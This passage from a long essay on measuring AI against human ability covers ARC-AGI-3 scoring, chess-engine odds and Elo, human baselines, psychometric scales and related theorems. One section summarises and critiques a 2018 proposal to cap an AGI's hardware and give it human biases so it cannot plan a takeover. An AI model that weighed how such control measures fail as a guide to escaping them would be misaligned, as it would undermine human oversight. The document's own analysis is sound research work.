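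It is debatable which harness allows the better comparison with people. Human testers remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage they didn't have. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats all companies' models alike, and because the organisation believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. It now reports results from both harnesses. It also ran Astra with a code interpreter, but warns against comparing that result directly with the human tests because the people had no such tool. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes further limits on entrants to ARC Prize's competition, where the hidden set runs offline, on one graphics processor, for nine hours.

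Whether Astra is judged to be at the human level depends on the harness, so a score reported without the harness is incomplete. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the standard harness.

### Whether ARC-AGI-3 can show superhuman efficiency

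ARC-AGI-3's human baseline comes from people who saw each game for the first time, usually ten or a few more per game. For every level, ARC Prize ranks those who finished it by how few actions they used and takes the upper median. If four or five people finished, this is the third-best. If the baseline is *h* actions and the AI system needs *a*, the system's score for the level is

(*h*/*a*)²

A system that matches the baseline gets 100%, and one that uses twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels carry more weight, so a system that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most 66.7% for the game.

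Each level's score is also capped. At launch, the cap was 100% and the baseline was the second-best person. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline changed to the median and the cap rose to 115% on 14 April. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the changes. Luck had affected the second-best scores, and players who easily beat the baseline on most levels could still finish below 100% because of one poor level.

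The foundation's paper is inconsistent about the new cap. According to the text, a level can earn at most 115%, but the printed formula caps *h*/*a* at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132%. ARC Prize's current documentation sets the limit at 115%. In either case, the total for a game, and therefore for the whole test, cannot exceed the human baseline of 100%, so extra credit on one level can only make up for a shortfall on another.

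A system that halves the human action count on every level thus gets the same total as one that equals it. *momom2's Shortform* objects that the scoring prevents anyone from measuring superhuman performance and in practice shows only whether a system matches the best human. The objection to the cap is right, but the baseline is the median of the people who finished, not the best human. That standard is still demanding because it excludes people who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

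The cap limits the score but not the action counts used to calculate it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures compare Astra and people on a common scale and show a difference in Astra's favour, which its score of 98.6% does not. ARC Prize obtained them from the data before the cap was applied, so it did not need to impair Astra.

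### Human-sized resources as a safety measure

In 2018, Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed permanently limiting the hardware and software of an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. They argued that it would be safer if these limits kept it at or below the human level. They estimated that the brain stores at most 10¹⁵ bits but recommended much less for the machine. They considered anything above ten gigabytes unsafe, because the system could then keep a copy of Wikipedia. They also wanted to slow its access to memory, add delays before decisions, stop it from rewriting its own code and give it human biases such as the planning fallacy, which would supposedly keep it from planning a successful takeover.

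*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) notes how closely this proposal ties safety to the properties of the human brain. This dependence is the proposal's main weakness, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognise much of the problem. Evolution did not necessarily give the brain the best possible algorithms, so a machine could do more than a brain with the same number of operations. It could also think better than a human at the same speed. They admit that a system so heavily constrained might not have general intelligence at all, that the design assumes brain-like neural networks will come first, and that it offers no route to a safe superintelligence. A ban on self-modification might also make it harder for people to correct the system.

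The biases are even less reliable. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that some could cause irrational behaviour. They hope that confirmation bias will strengthen a machine's belief that it should help people, but it would equally strengthen the opposite belief. A machine with the planning fallacy might start a takeover it couldn't finish, which could still do great harm.

One of their arguments also applies to measurement. To match a machine to human limits in general, its designers would have to specify which questions a person can answer in a given time and what answers that person is likely to give. A system with that information could pass a Turing test, so writing the specification is at least as hard as building such a system. Giving two reasoners equal hardware is much easier, but it doesn't make them equally able.

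### Weakened engines and human mistakes

Chess players have used weakened engines for decades because the best engines are far too strong to be enjoyable opponents. A common way to weaken an engine is to reduce its search or make it sometimes play a move it has calculated to be worse. With suitable settings, the engine will score about 50% against a club player. Its games may still look strange, with a long run of excellent moves interrupted by a blunder that few club players would make.

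Researchers trained the chess engine Maia's neural networks on online games between people of similar strength, to predict the move a person would play rather than the best move. Maia matches people's moves, including their mistakes, more often than weakened conventional engines do. A weakened engine and Maia can therefore have the same rating but make different errors. Both are comparable to a club player in score, but Maia is harder to distinguish from one.

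Results from Maia or a weakened engine provide little information about a strong engine at full power. Maia learned to play as people do, so it isn't a weakened version of a strong engine. A weakened engine's rating applies only to that version, and estimating the full engine's strength requires knowing how strength grows with search. An evaluator could measure that growth at several low settings and extend the trend, but the trend might not continue beyond the range in which humans can still compete.

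### When the gap is too wide to measure

An evaluator might prefer to test the unimpaired system directly and let it win. The Elo rating system shows why this is a poor way to find out how far ahead it is. Elo ratings are numbers for players' strength, chosen so that the difference between two players predicts their results. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If the stronger player's rating is *D* points higher, the weaker player's expected score per game is

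1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. Each additional 400 points in the rating gap multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten, so a gap of 400 gives the weaker player 1/11, or about 0.09. A gap of 800 gives 1/101, or about one point in 100 games.

Evaluators can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the rating gap from game results. If the weaker player's average score is *s*, the estimated gap is 400 × log₁₀((1 − *s*)/*s*). Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that Tang, a grandmaster, took 4 points out of 44 from an early version of the engine Leela. Leela scored ten times as many points as Tang, so the estimated gap is 400. Tang won one game and drew six. If he had lost the game he won, the estimate would have been 454.

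When the true gap is 800 rating points, the estimate depends almost entirely on the weaker player's rare wins and draws. In a match of 100 games, one win for the weaker player gives an estimate of 798, a single draw gives 920, and two wins give 676. If there are no draws, the weaker player has a 37% chance of scoring nothing, which makes the estimate infinite. That chance would be 73% if the true gap were 1,000, so a score of zero does little to distinguish a gap of 800 from one of 1,000. Near equality, scoring 51 points out of 100 instead of 50 changes the estimate by only 7 rating points.

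### Odds as a measuring device

Giving odds makes each game in a lopsided contest informative again. On the chess site Lichess, the volunteer project Leela Chess Zero runs versions of its engine that start without a knight, a rook or a queen. These versions have played more than a million games, some in matches against strong grandmasters.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the results below against David Navara and Awonder Liang, and Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) gives the result against Aleksandr Lenderman. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes the games against Hikaru Nakamura, who also drew a match at queen odds with very little time per player. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers 17 players at rook odds, from strong amateurs to an international master, the title below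 grandmaster. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize challenge in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. The last column uses the Elo formula to convert each score into a measure of how far above its opponents Leela performed at those odds.

| Opponent | Odds | Time for the human | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score | Elo gap at these odds |
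|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navara | Knight | Fast | 2, 2, 6 | 30% | −147 |
| Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | 14, 2, 2 | 83% | +280 |
| Liang | Knight | Fast | 6, 7, 1 | 68% | +130 |
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14 points to 2 | 88% | +338 |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | 7, 5, 2 | 68% | +130 |
| Jerusalem players | Rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | 18, 8, 5 | 71% | +155 |
| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | 14 points to 20 | 41% | −62 |

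In every match, both sides scored enough points to give a finite estimate of the rating gap between them. In Jerusalem, Leela took 22 points and the humans took 9, which corresponds to a gap of 155 rating points. The humans' average rating was 2166, so Leela Chess Zero gives Leela a rating of 2321 at rook odds. The estimates are uncertain because the matches were short, but more games would make them more precise.

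An evaluator can learn a fair amount about an unimpaired reasoner from its results when impaired. Leela without a rook still plays as well as it can, so its full ability affects every game. If an evaluator knows how many rating points Leela loses by playing without the rook, they can add those points back. Outside games, an evaluator could similarly give human test-takers extra time or better tools, but would need to know how much those help.

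### What a missing piece is worth

Ideally, we would measure the value of odds in rating points by subtracting Leela's rating with the odds from its rating without them. Matches against humans can hardly measure the rating without odds, but they can show the difference between two sizes of odds. Based on Nakamura's results, Leela was 338 points ahead of him at knight odds and 130 ahead at rook odds, so giving up a rook instead of a knight reduced its lead by about 208 points. Other conditions also affected this difference. Leela benefited from hardware improvements between the matches, and having the white pieces in eight of the fourteen rook-odds games helped Nakamura.

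Another method is to find the rating at which people break even. For games with long time limits, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates this at about 2600 for knight odds and 2400 for rook odds, again 200 points apart. The same report values a missing knight at about three pawns and a missing rook at about four. If every pawn were worth 200 points, Leela would have a rating of about 3200 without odds. However, the first three pawns of advantage may not be worth as many rating points per pawn as the fourth. The pawn values are also partly based on the Jerusalem results, so they are not independent support. Evaluators could use games between engines to measure advantages smaller than three pawns, but would then have to assume that odds have the same value for engines as for people.

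That assumption is doubtful, because the value already varies between groups of people. In Jerusalem, Leela's rating was 2417 against titled players and, by subtraction, about 2,200 against the rest. With only 17 and 14 games, chance could explain this difference, but Leela Chess Zero says the pattern is normal for its odds engines and attributes it to their settings. Because these settings assume an opponent strong enough to break even, Leela often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone badly. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

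Time makes an even larger difference. At rook odds, Leela's rating was 2909 in blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, but 2321 when the Jerusalem players had ninety minutes each. Players normally play about 500 points better with that much extra time, so the remaining difference of nearly 100 points suggests that a rook is worth more to someone with time to use it.

Practice matters too. Xiong was the only player to finish the queen-for-knight challenge with more wins than losses, though he had a losing record on his first day. He said that his many earlier games against the queen-odds version had helped.

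The system can also get better at playing with a handicap. Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, but Navara clearly beat Leela, while Liang lost to it nine months later. In between, the project had replaced Leela's ordinary network with one trained specially for odds games. Sadler explains that at odds, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that Leela often has to accept an even worse position to get winning chances. A network that is good at this isn't necessarily better at normal chess. The odds matches therefore measure a somewhat different skill, and adding back the value of a knight would not give an exact rating for ordinary play.

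Leela had limited computing resources and gave odds in both the Jerusalem games and its match against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, so it was not strictly at "full strength" in either event. In Jerusalem, it played at blitz speed on home computers, with one machine handling up to twelve games at once. For the Benjamin match, the project limited the engine to 20,000 positions per move.

Finally, the rating depends on which population of players defines the scale. Leela Chess Zero calculated four ratings for Leela from the same queen-for-knight games: 2614 on the international federation's scale for long games, 2582 on the federation's blitz scale, 2860 on Lichess's blitz scale, and 3036 on Chess.com's blitz scale.

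## Placing humans and machines on one scale

A crane's strength can be compared with a weightlifter's, even if the crane lifts a hundred times as much, because both loads can be measured in kilograms. If reasoning has a common scale like this, nobody has to impair a superhuman reasoner to compare it with people.

A scale that covers humans and machines has to measure the same ability in both. Both must take the test under fair conditions, and the evaluator must describe the group of people who produced the human results.

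### The same ability in both

Sühr and colleagues explain how evaluators can check a test for measurement invariance between humans and machines. Evaluators fit the statistical model behind the test separately to human and machine answers, then compare the estimated parameters. If the parameters differ by more than chance would explain, the test doesn't work the same way for both groups. Either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in machines, if they have it at all.

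*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that gives psychological tests to language models, collects evidence of such failures. One study in the review concluded that the HEXACO personality tests do not apply to language models, because key personality factors may be missing. Failures in tests of ability can be harder to see. In some results the review describes, leading reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, matched human accuracy but often relied on shortcut rules that the test's designers did not intend.

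Humans and machines can be placed on one scale even if they use different methods, just as a crane and a weightlifter can be compared by how much they lift. Using a shortcut instead of a puzzle's intended rule becomes a problem when evaluators use the score to predict performance beyond the test. A person who has found the intended rule will probably solve a new puzzle that depends on it, while a model that found a shortcut may fail when the shortcut stops working.

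### Performance and competence

A test-taker may also know more than the test allows it to show. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies cognitive science's distinction between competence, which is a system's underlying knowledge, and performance, which is what the system does when prompted to use that knowledge. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They have the knowledge but lack the hand control to show it when holding a toy.

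Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't speak English, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His failure to do so made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

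Firestone describes several ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, such as giving the machine human limits. In one example from image recognition, a team placed a model of the human retina in front of several neural networks and looked for small changes to a picture of a cat that would make the networks classify it as a dog. The changes that worked gave the cat doglike features, and people who saw the altered picture briefly also called it a dog. The eye accounted for some of the difference between people and machines in earlier examples of such trickery, which had seemed to show that the two process images in completely different ways.

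Evaluators can also impose the machine's limits on people. Some networks must choose from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why they confidently label a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose among labels from that list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

Humans and machines sometimes need different versions of the same task. In one experiment, people recognised objects in ever smaller pieces of a photograph until their accuracy suddenly collapsed, while the accuracy of networks declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the pieces by testing people. When another team chose pieces by testing networks, the networks' accuracy also collapsed suddenly.

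Only the retina experiment impaired the machine, and it did so to find out where a difference came from. To measure how much a machine can do, it makes more sense to remove the obstacles for both people and machines. But once they get different material, the evaluator has to show that both versions still measure the same thing.

A difference that remains under fair conditions is better evidence, but it may apply only to the machines tested. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same. People find this trivial, but nine networks without feedback connections performed at or near chance, and the researchers inferred that such networks have a fundamental limitation. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary in visual reasoning tasks, contrary to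 earlier suggestions.

### Faults in human baselines

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. It also recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Identical conditions are easier to specify than fair ones, but they aren't always fair. For example, two hundred questions will tire a person but not a program, so an evaluator who isn't trying to measure fatigue should give people fewer questions or more breaks.

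Published human baselines often fall short of basic standards. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, examined the evidence behind claims in Stanford's AI Index Report that AI had overtaken people at some tasks. For the language tasks, they found that various sources left out the number of participants, how researchers recruited them, how much their results varied or exactly what they had to do. A claim about image classification relied on one human annotator. When only one person is tested, a small lead for the machine might disappear if someone else took the test.

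According to Romero and colleagues, a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues found small or convenience samples, people and models answering different questions, and results reported without uncertainty. These faults can make the baseline too low or too high. Bored crowd workers make people look worse than they are, so a machine can appear superhuman too early. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of the opposite bias, "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. An evaluator who faults a model for an error without checking how often people make it may be doing this.

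*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report any differences between the human test and the AI test. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and to provide another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgment.

### A scale for everyone alive

Romero and colleagues try to escape the dependence on particular samples by making the whole world population the reference group for every benchmark.

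The text questions, all with public human success rates, came from five sources. Two were international school tests, PISA for fifteen-year-olds and TIMSS for younger pupils. The others were the ICAR reasoning tests, 13 timed reasoning questions from the UK Biobank study, and 401 questions from ReliabilityBench, a test set for language models. A language model rated how much each question demanded of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, from level 0 to level 5 or above.

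Language models then estimated what share of the world's people would answer each question correctly. They received the question, the success rate of the people who had actually taken it and a description of both populations, and had to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. If the estimated share is *p*, the question's difficulty is

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

where the base *B*, originally 10, is the factor by which the share falls from one level to the next.

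Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers tested the method on a shorter extrapolation. They gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or older participants, and asked them to estimate the rate among everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average and correlated with the true rates at 0.92 to 0.98. On TIMSS, the average error was 12 to 16 points and the correlation was about 0.5 to 0.7.

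Romero and colleagues also compare the subgroups' unadjusted rates with the full sample's, which makes the results less impressive. On ICAR, the unadjusted rates have a correlation of about 0.95 and an average error of 6.8 points, so the language models did reduce the error considerably. On TIMSS, the unadjusted correlation is about 0.83, which is higher than the language models achieved, so the models seem to have made the ranking of questions worse. The test was also fairly easy because the members of each subgroup were part of the full sample.

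Extrapolating from the people tested to everyone alive is a much larger step, and it has not been checked against data. The researchers observed that errors in the TIMSS results grew with cultural distance, and acknowledge that language models have Western biases. The scale's reference to the world population is therefore an estimate by AI systems, well supported for short extrapolations on one kind of test.

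The calibration also showed that the rise in difficulty from one level to the next differs between abilities. The best-fitting base was about 32 for volume (the amount of material in a task), 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and 5.1 for knowledge. Going from level 1 to level 5 therefore divides the share of people who succeed by about a million for volume but only by about 680 for knowledge. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was close to 1, so people succeed about equally often at every level, and the levels do not yet measure human difficulty. Romero and colleagues suggest moving some levels and finding harder questions.

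Even a well-calibrated scale would be useless for comparison if questions that are hard for people were not hard for machines. Romero and colleagues reply that human and machine errors are correlated when researchers find a good measure of difficulty. On addition and anagrams, for example, the success rate of language models falls smoothly as the problems get harder. The time a task takes a skilled person also predicts how often AI systems complete it.

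### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that any single scale can compare humans and machines on intelligence as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list or weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible one would give a very different number.

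An IQ score doesn't solve the problem of placing humans and machines on one scale. In people, skill at IQ puzzles may go together with a wider set of abilities, which gives the score some meaning beyond the puzzles. Machines have a different structure and history, so they need not share this pattern. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine abilities in unfamiliar ways, even within a domain. For example, an image classifier may recognise objects reliably under a huge range of conditions and still confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which don't show that humans lack general intelligence.

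Their argument is strong against a single number for intelligence but weaker against separate scales for separate abilities. Romero and colleagues already avoid a single number by using 18 scales. But uneven performance within a domain is a problem for separate scales too, because a reasoner's level on a scale is meaningful only if it usually succeeds below that level and usually fails above it. A system that solved problems only one person in a million can solve, but failed many that half of all people can solve, would have no clear level. Evaluators can test for this by plotting success against difficulty. The smooth curves for addition and anagrams suggest that some abilities can be measured on a scale, but each of the others needs to be tested separately.

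### Matching people or reaching a minimum

A made-up profile of five abilities shows why a machine that has developed unevenly must be impaired to meet one standard but not another. In this example, every ability has a sound scale, and a reference adult is at level 2 on each.

| Ability | Reference adult | System at first | System later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Factual recall | 2 | 6 | 7 |
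| Reading | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Planning | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Spatial reasoning | 2 | 1 | 2 |

At first, whether the system ranks above or below the adult depends on how the abilities are weighted. If all five count equally, the system's average is 4.6, far above the adult's 2. If spatial reasoning makes up 90% of the total and the other four share the rest equally, the system's average is 1.45, below the adult's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to this arbitrariness.

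The later system is at least as good as the adult at everything. Its average is above 2 under any weighting that includes an ability other than spatial reasoning, so the choice among these weightings affects only the size of its lead. A reasoner that surpasses people in every ability can therefore rank above them even if intelligence has no natural unit.

If "human-level" means reaching at least level 2 in every ability, the later system qualifies without impairment. If it means matching the adult in every ability, someone has to lower the system's arithmetic by seven levels, its recall by five, its reading by three and its planning by one. A system could match the adult without impairment only if all its abilities were at level 2 at the same time, but machines passed people at arithmetic decades ago. A looser standard might accept any level that some person reaches. If the best people were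 at level 5 in everything, only arithmetic and recall would need lowering.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "strict AGI" for a system that behaves indistinguishably from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. Chatbots already have some skills far beyond the human range. Even if developers fixed all the chatbots' weaknesses, she writes, these skills would have to be "dumbed down" to meet that standard. Schneider concludes that people who wait for AI to act just like humans before they expect superintelligence may be caught off guard.

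The minimum standard also has a drawback, because it depends on which abilities are on the list. Adding a sixth ability can make the standard harder to meet but never easier. If the list were extremely long, a system could be far better than people at almost everything and still fail because of one obscure ability.

### A theorem about strict definitions

The most demanding list would contain every individual problem. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, adopt a definition of this kind and prove that a system cannot satisfy it while also being accurate and trusted. Their definitions concern a system that receives a problem and either solves it or abstains, for instance by answering "don't know":

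- The system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It answers every problem correctly or abstains. If it works partly by chance, any answer that it gives with a probability above zero must be correct.
- A set of people *trusts* the system if every one of them assumes that it is accurate.
- The system is a *human-level reasoning system* if it can solve, with some probability above zero, every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

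By the theorem, a system that is accurate and trusted by some set of people is not a human-level reasoning system. The result holds for checking programs, planning, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

The basic proof resembles Gödel's and Turing's results about the limits of proof and computation. Suppose the system *A* checks whether programs always finish, and someone writes a program *G* that runs *A* on *G* itself. If *A* outputs that *G* always finishes, *G* goes into an endless loop. If *A* outputs anything else, *G* stops immediately.

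If *A*'s answer were that *G* always finishes, *G* would run forever and the answer would be wrong. An accurate *A* therefore never gives this answer, so *G* always finishes. Anyone who assumes that *A* is accurate can use this reasoning to prove that *G* always finishes, but *A* cannot give that answer. This short version assumes that *A* always finishes and uses no randomness, and the full proof removes both assumptions.

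Weaker requirements don't remove the problem entirely. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that always finishes and only has to be calibrated, meaning that its probability of saying that a program halts must be within 0.25 of the program's true probability of halting. Some program still provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, yet the system always abstains on it. Training the system to handle *G* doesn't help either, because someone can write a new *G* for the improved system.

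The theorem shows that a strict definition of "human-level" can be a poor match for what evaluators want to know. A reasoner could be superhuman at every problem that anyone cares about and still not count as human-level because of one program written to defeat it. The theorem does not show that people reason better than machines. Panigrahy and Sharan say that a system with this limitation could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they distinguish their result from older arguments that Gödel's work puts human minds beyond any machine.

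The definition also depends on what people believe about the system. People can prove that *G* finishes only because they assume that *A* is accurate. If they stopped trusting *A*, they would lose this proof and *G* would no longer count against *A*, even though *A* would give the same answers. A system's place on a scale of ability shouldn't depend on whether people trust it. An evaluator can avoid this problem by requiring a high success rate on a described set of tasks instead of success on every problem a person can solve.

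### Whether abler models resemble people less

If superior ability made machines behave less like people, a low humanlikeness score could be a sign of strength. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It presents CogGym, a platform that gives language models the same experiments that cognitive scientists have given to people. The researchers tested 50 models on the first release, which contains 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly on common-sense reasoning.

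For each experiment, the researchers used *R*², the square of the correlation, to measure how closely the models' average answers followed people's. *R*² is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly. To see how much agreement was possible, the researchers split the human participants into random halves, compared the halves with each other, and corrected for the smaller samples.

| Type of experiment | Best model's *R*² | Human reference |
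|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The gap doesn't seem to come from unreliable human data. The researchers repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants, whose average answers matched the original human averages with an *R*² of 0.84. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62 on the same experiments. Among models with published weights, larger ones behaved more like people, the opposite of what one would expect if greater ability made models behave less like people.

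Wu and colleagues also checked directly whether models differ from people because they are more capable, but only 11 of the 258 experiments came from papers that reported accuracy. In those experiments, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini's answers were also more humanlike in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to people's (a correlation of 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.93).

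This is evidence that superior ability doesn't explain Gemini's differences from people on these tasks, but we can infer little from it about a superhuman reasoner, because Gemini was slightly below the human average in these eleven experiments. While a model is less accurate than people, fixing its errors brings its answers closer to theirs, since people are mostly right. Once it is more accurate than people, further improvement means answering correctly where they usually go wrong, which should make its answers less humanlike, though these experiments can't test that.

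Most of the other experiments involve judgments without an agreed right answer, such as how much blame someone deserves. Wu and colleagues consider humanlikeness especially worth studying in these cases. *R*² still places a model on a scale, but the scale measures resemblance to people, so it cannot rank a model above them.

### Testing people and AI together

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue that comparing AI with people is often the wrong goal, because tests of machines against people encourage developers to build replacements for human workers. They want evaluators to measure how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. Such tests would reward systems for asking useful questions, admitting uncertainty and helping their users learn. The most accurate system isn't always the best partner, because people may struggle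 to predict when a complex system will be wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues propose a first benchmark that would use real problems from open-source software projects. Developers would work alone, with an AI system in real time, or with one that works separately from them. The system would also work alone. Evaluators would measure how many problems each arrangement solved and how long this took. They would also record whether people accepted good suggestions, rejected bad ones, and became better at working unaided. The researchers admit that such tests are slow and expensive, and that results depend on how skilled the participants are at using AI. They would therefore reserve full tests with people mainly for systems close to release.

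The approach avoids much of the difficulty with common scales, since both sides of the comparison include a person and evaluators count the same results for each. It also suits some questions about danger, such as whether an AI system helps someone make a weapon. This means testing the person and the AI together, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that examining the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

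The score of a team made up of a human and a machine is a poor measure of a superhuman reasoner. Suppose a developer alone solves 40% of the problems, the system alone solves 90%, and the two together solve 85%, because the developer sometimes rejects a correct solution. The developer gains 45 percentage points by working with the system, which is what an employer may want to know. But the developer lowers the system's score by 5 points, and evaluators can see this only because they also tested the system alone. As the system's lead grows, a person can add less to its score and can lower it more by making mistakes.

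Kulveit and colleagues still see a need for standalone tests, which they say serve a different purpose and are essential for applications such as autonomous driving. Any system that may act without a person checking each step also needs them, and its tests have to include problems that it cannot already solve.

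## How tests of ability fail above the human range

An arithmetic test for ten-year-olds can't show which of two engineers is better at mathematics, because both will answer every question correctly. A test designed for people can fail in the same way when its questions are too easy for a superhuman reasoner. It can also fail because people define its scale, because its answer key contains human mistakes, or because it measures a question's difficulty by how long people take to answer it.

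### Running out of hard questions

Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many modern exams, makes it possible to calculate how much a test reveals about a strong test-taker. In its simplest model, each test-taker has an ability and each question has a difficulty, both on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 95% when ability is three units above the difficulty and 99.75% when it is six units above. These chances follow the Elo formula in different units, with one unit of ability equal to about 174 rating points.

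An examiner learns most from a question whose outcome is uncertain. In the model, the information from one question is *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of a correct answer. This is 0.25 at an even chance and approaches zero as success becomes certain. The standard error of the ability estimate, roughly the size of a typical error, is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table gives results for a test of 100 equally difficult questions.

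| Ability above difficulty | Expected correct answers | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.20 | almost none |
| 3 | 95.3 | 0.47 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 99.8 | 2.0 | 78% |
| 8 | 99.97 | 5.5 | 97% |

The estimates in the last two rows are less reliable than their standard errors suggest. A perfect score makes the estimated ability infinite, just as the estimated Elo gap is infinite when the weaker player scores nothing in a match. An evaluator can therefore hardly tell a lead of six units from a lead of eight.

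Adding more questions of the same kind helps little. For a reasoner whose ability is six units above the questions' difficulty, the evaluator would need about 10,000 of them to bring the standard error back down to 0.2. Harder questions are far more efficient, since one whose difficulty matches the reasoner's ability gives as much information as 101 of the easy ones.

The evaluator must also find out how difficult the harder questions are, which a human-calibrated test does by counting how many people fail them. By the same formula, if 100 people try a question six units above their ability, there is a 78% chance that all of them fail, and at eight units the chance is 97%. A sample of people therefore can't calibrate the questions that would best measure a reasoner far above them.

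### Scores that rank people

An IQ score measures how a person ranks among other people. Test designers fit the scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. About one person in six scores above 115, one in 44 above 130 and one in 740 above 145.

The curve used to assign IQ scores extends beyond the rarest rank possible in a finite population. Among eight billion people, the rarest rank is one in eight billion, which corresponds to an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 200 would belong to one person in about 76 billion. The formula can still produce that score, but it doesn't describe a rank that anyone could hold. Romero and colleagues' tenfold scale stops just below level 10 for the same reason.

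Designers set the scale of an IQ test by testing a sample of people, and a sample of 2,000 will contain on average one person who scores above 149. Higher scores depend on the assumption that the bell curve keeps its shape where the designers have almost no data.

In August 2026, one attempt to estimate an IQ equivalent for AI systems used the results of mathematics competitions. About 4.1 million Americans are born each year, and six young people a year make the national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is about one in 680,000, which corresponds to an IQ of 170. An American achieves a perfect score at the Olympiad about once every two years, or one in eight million, which corresponds to 177. AI systems scored all 42 points in July 2026, so this method puts their "Math IQ" at 177 or higher.

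The conversion from rarity to IQ is correct, but the estimate of rarity is doubtful. The team has six members however many students are good enough to join it, and other people with the same talent may never have trained for competitions. If ten times as many Americans could have reached the team's standard, the rarity would be one in 68,000 and the IQ estimate would fall from 170 to about 163. The result also concerns one kind of mathematics under contest conditions, so it is weak evidence about a machine's other abilities.

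Two systems that both earned a perfect 42 points would also get the same IQ equivalent, "at least 177," even if one reasoned better. A harder contest would separate them, but because IQ equivalents are based on rarity among people, their scores could rise by only another 18 points. Beyond that limit, systems with different abilities rank the same. For example, a pocket calculator and a supercomputer have the same rank among people at multiplication because both multiply large numbers faster than anyone alive.

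### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose 8 answers in the key to a 100-question test are wrong. A reasoner that answers every question correctly scores 92, while one that gives the same answers as the key, including the 8 wrong ones, scores 100. Correcting the second reasoner's mistakes would lower its score.

The harm from errors in an answer key depends on whether the test-takers share them. If they don't, the errors mainly bring scores closer together. On a 100-problem test with eight wrong answers in its key, two reasoners that are right 96% and 99% of the time would score about 88 and 91, in the correct order. If one of them shares the key's errors, the order can reverse. These errors also matter more as reasoners improve. They have little effect on the score of a system that solves 20 of the 100 problems, but they account for most of the points lost by a system that solves nearly all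 of them.

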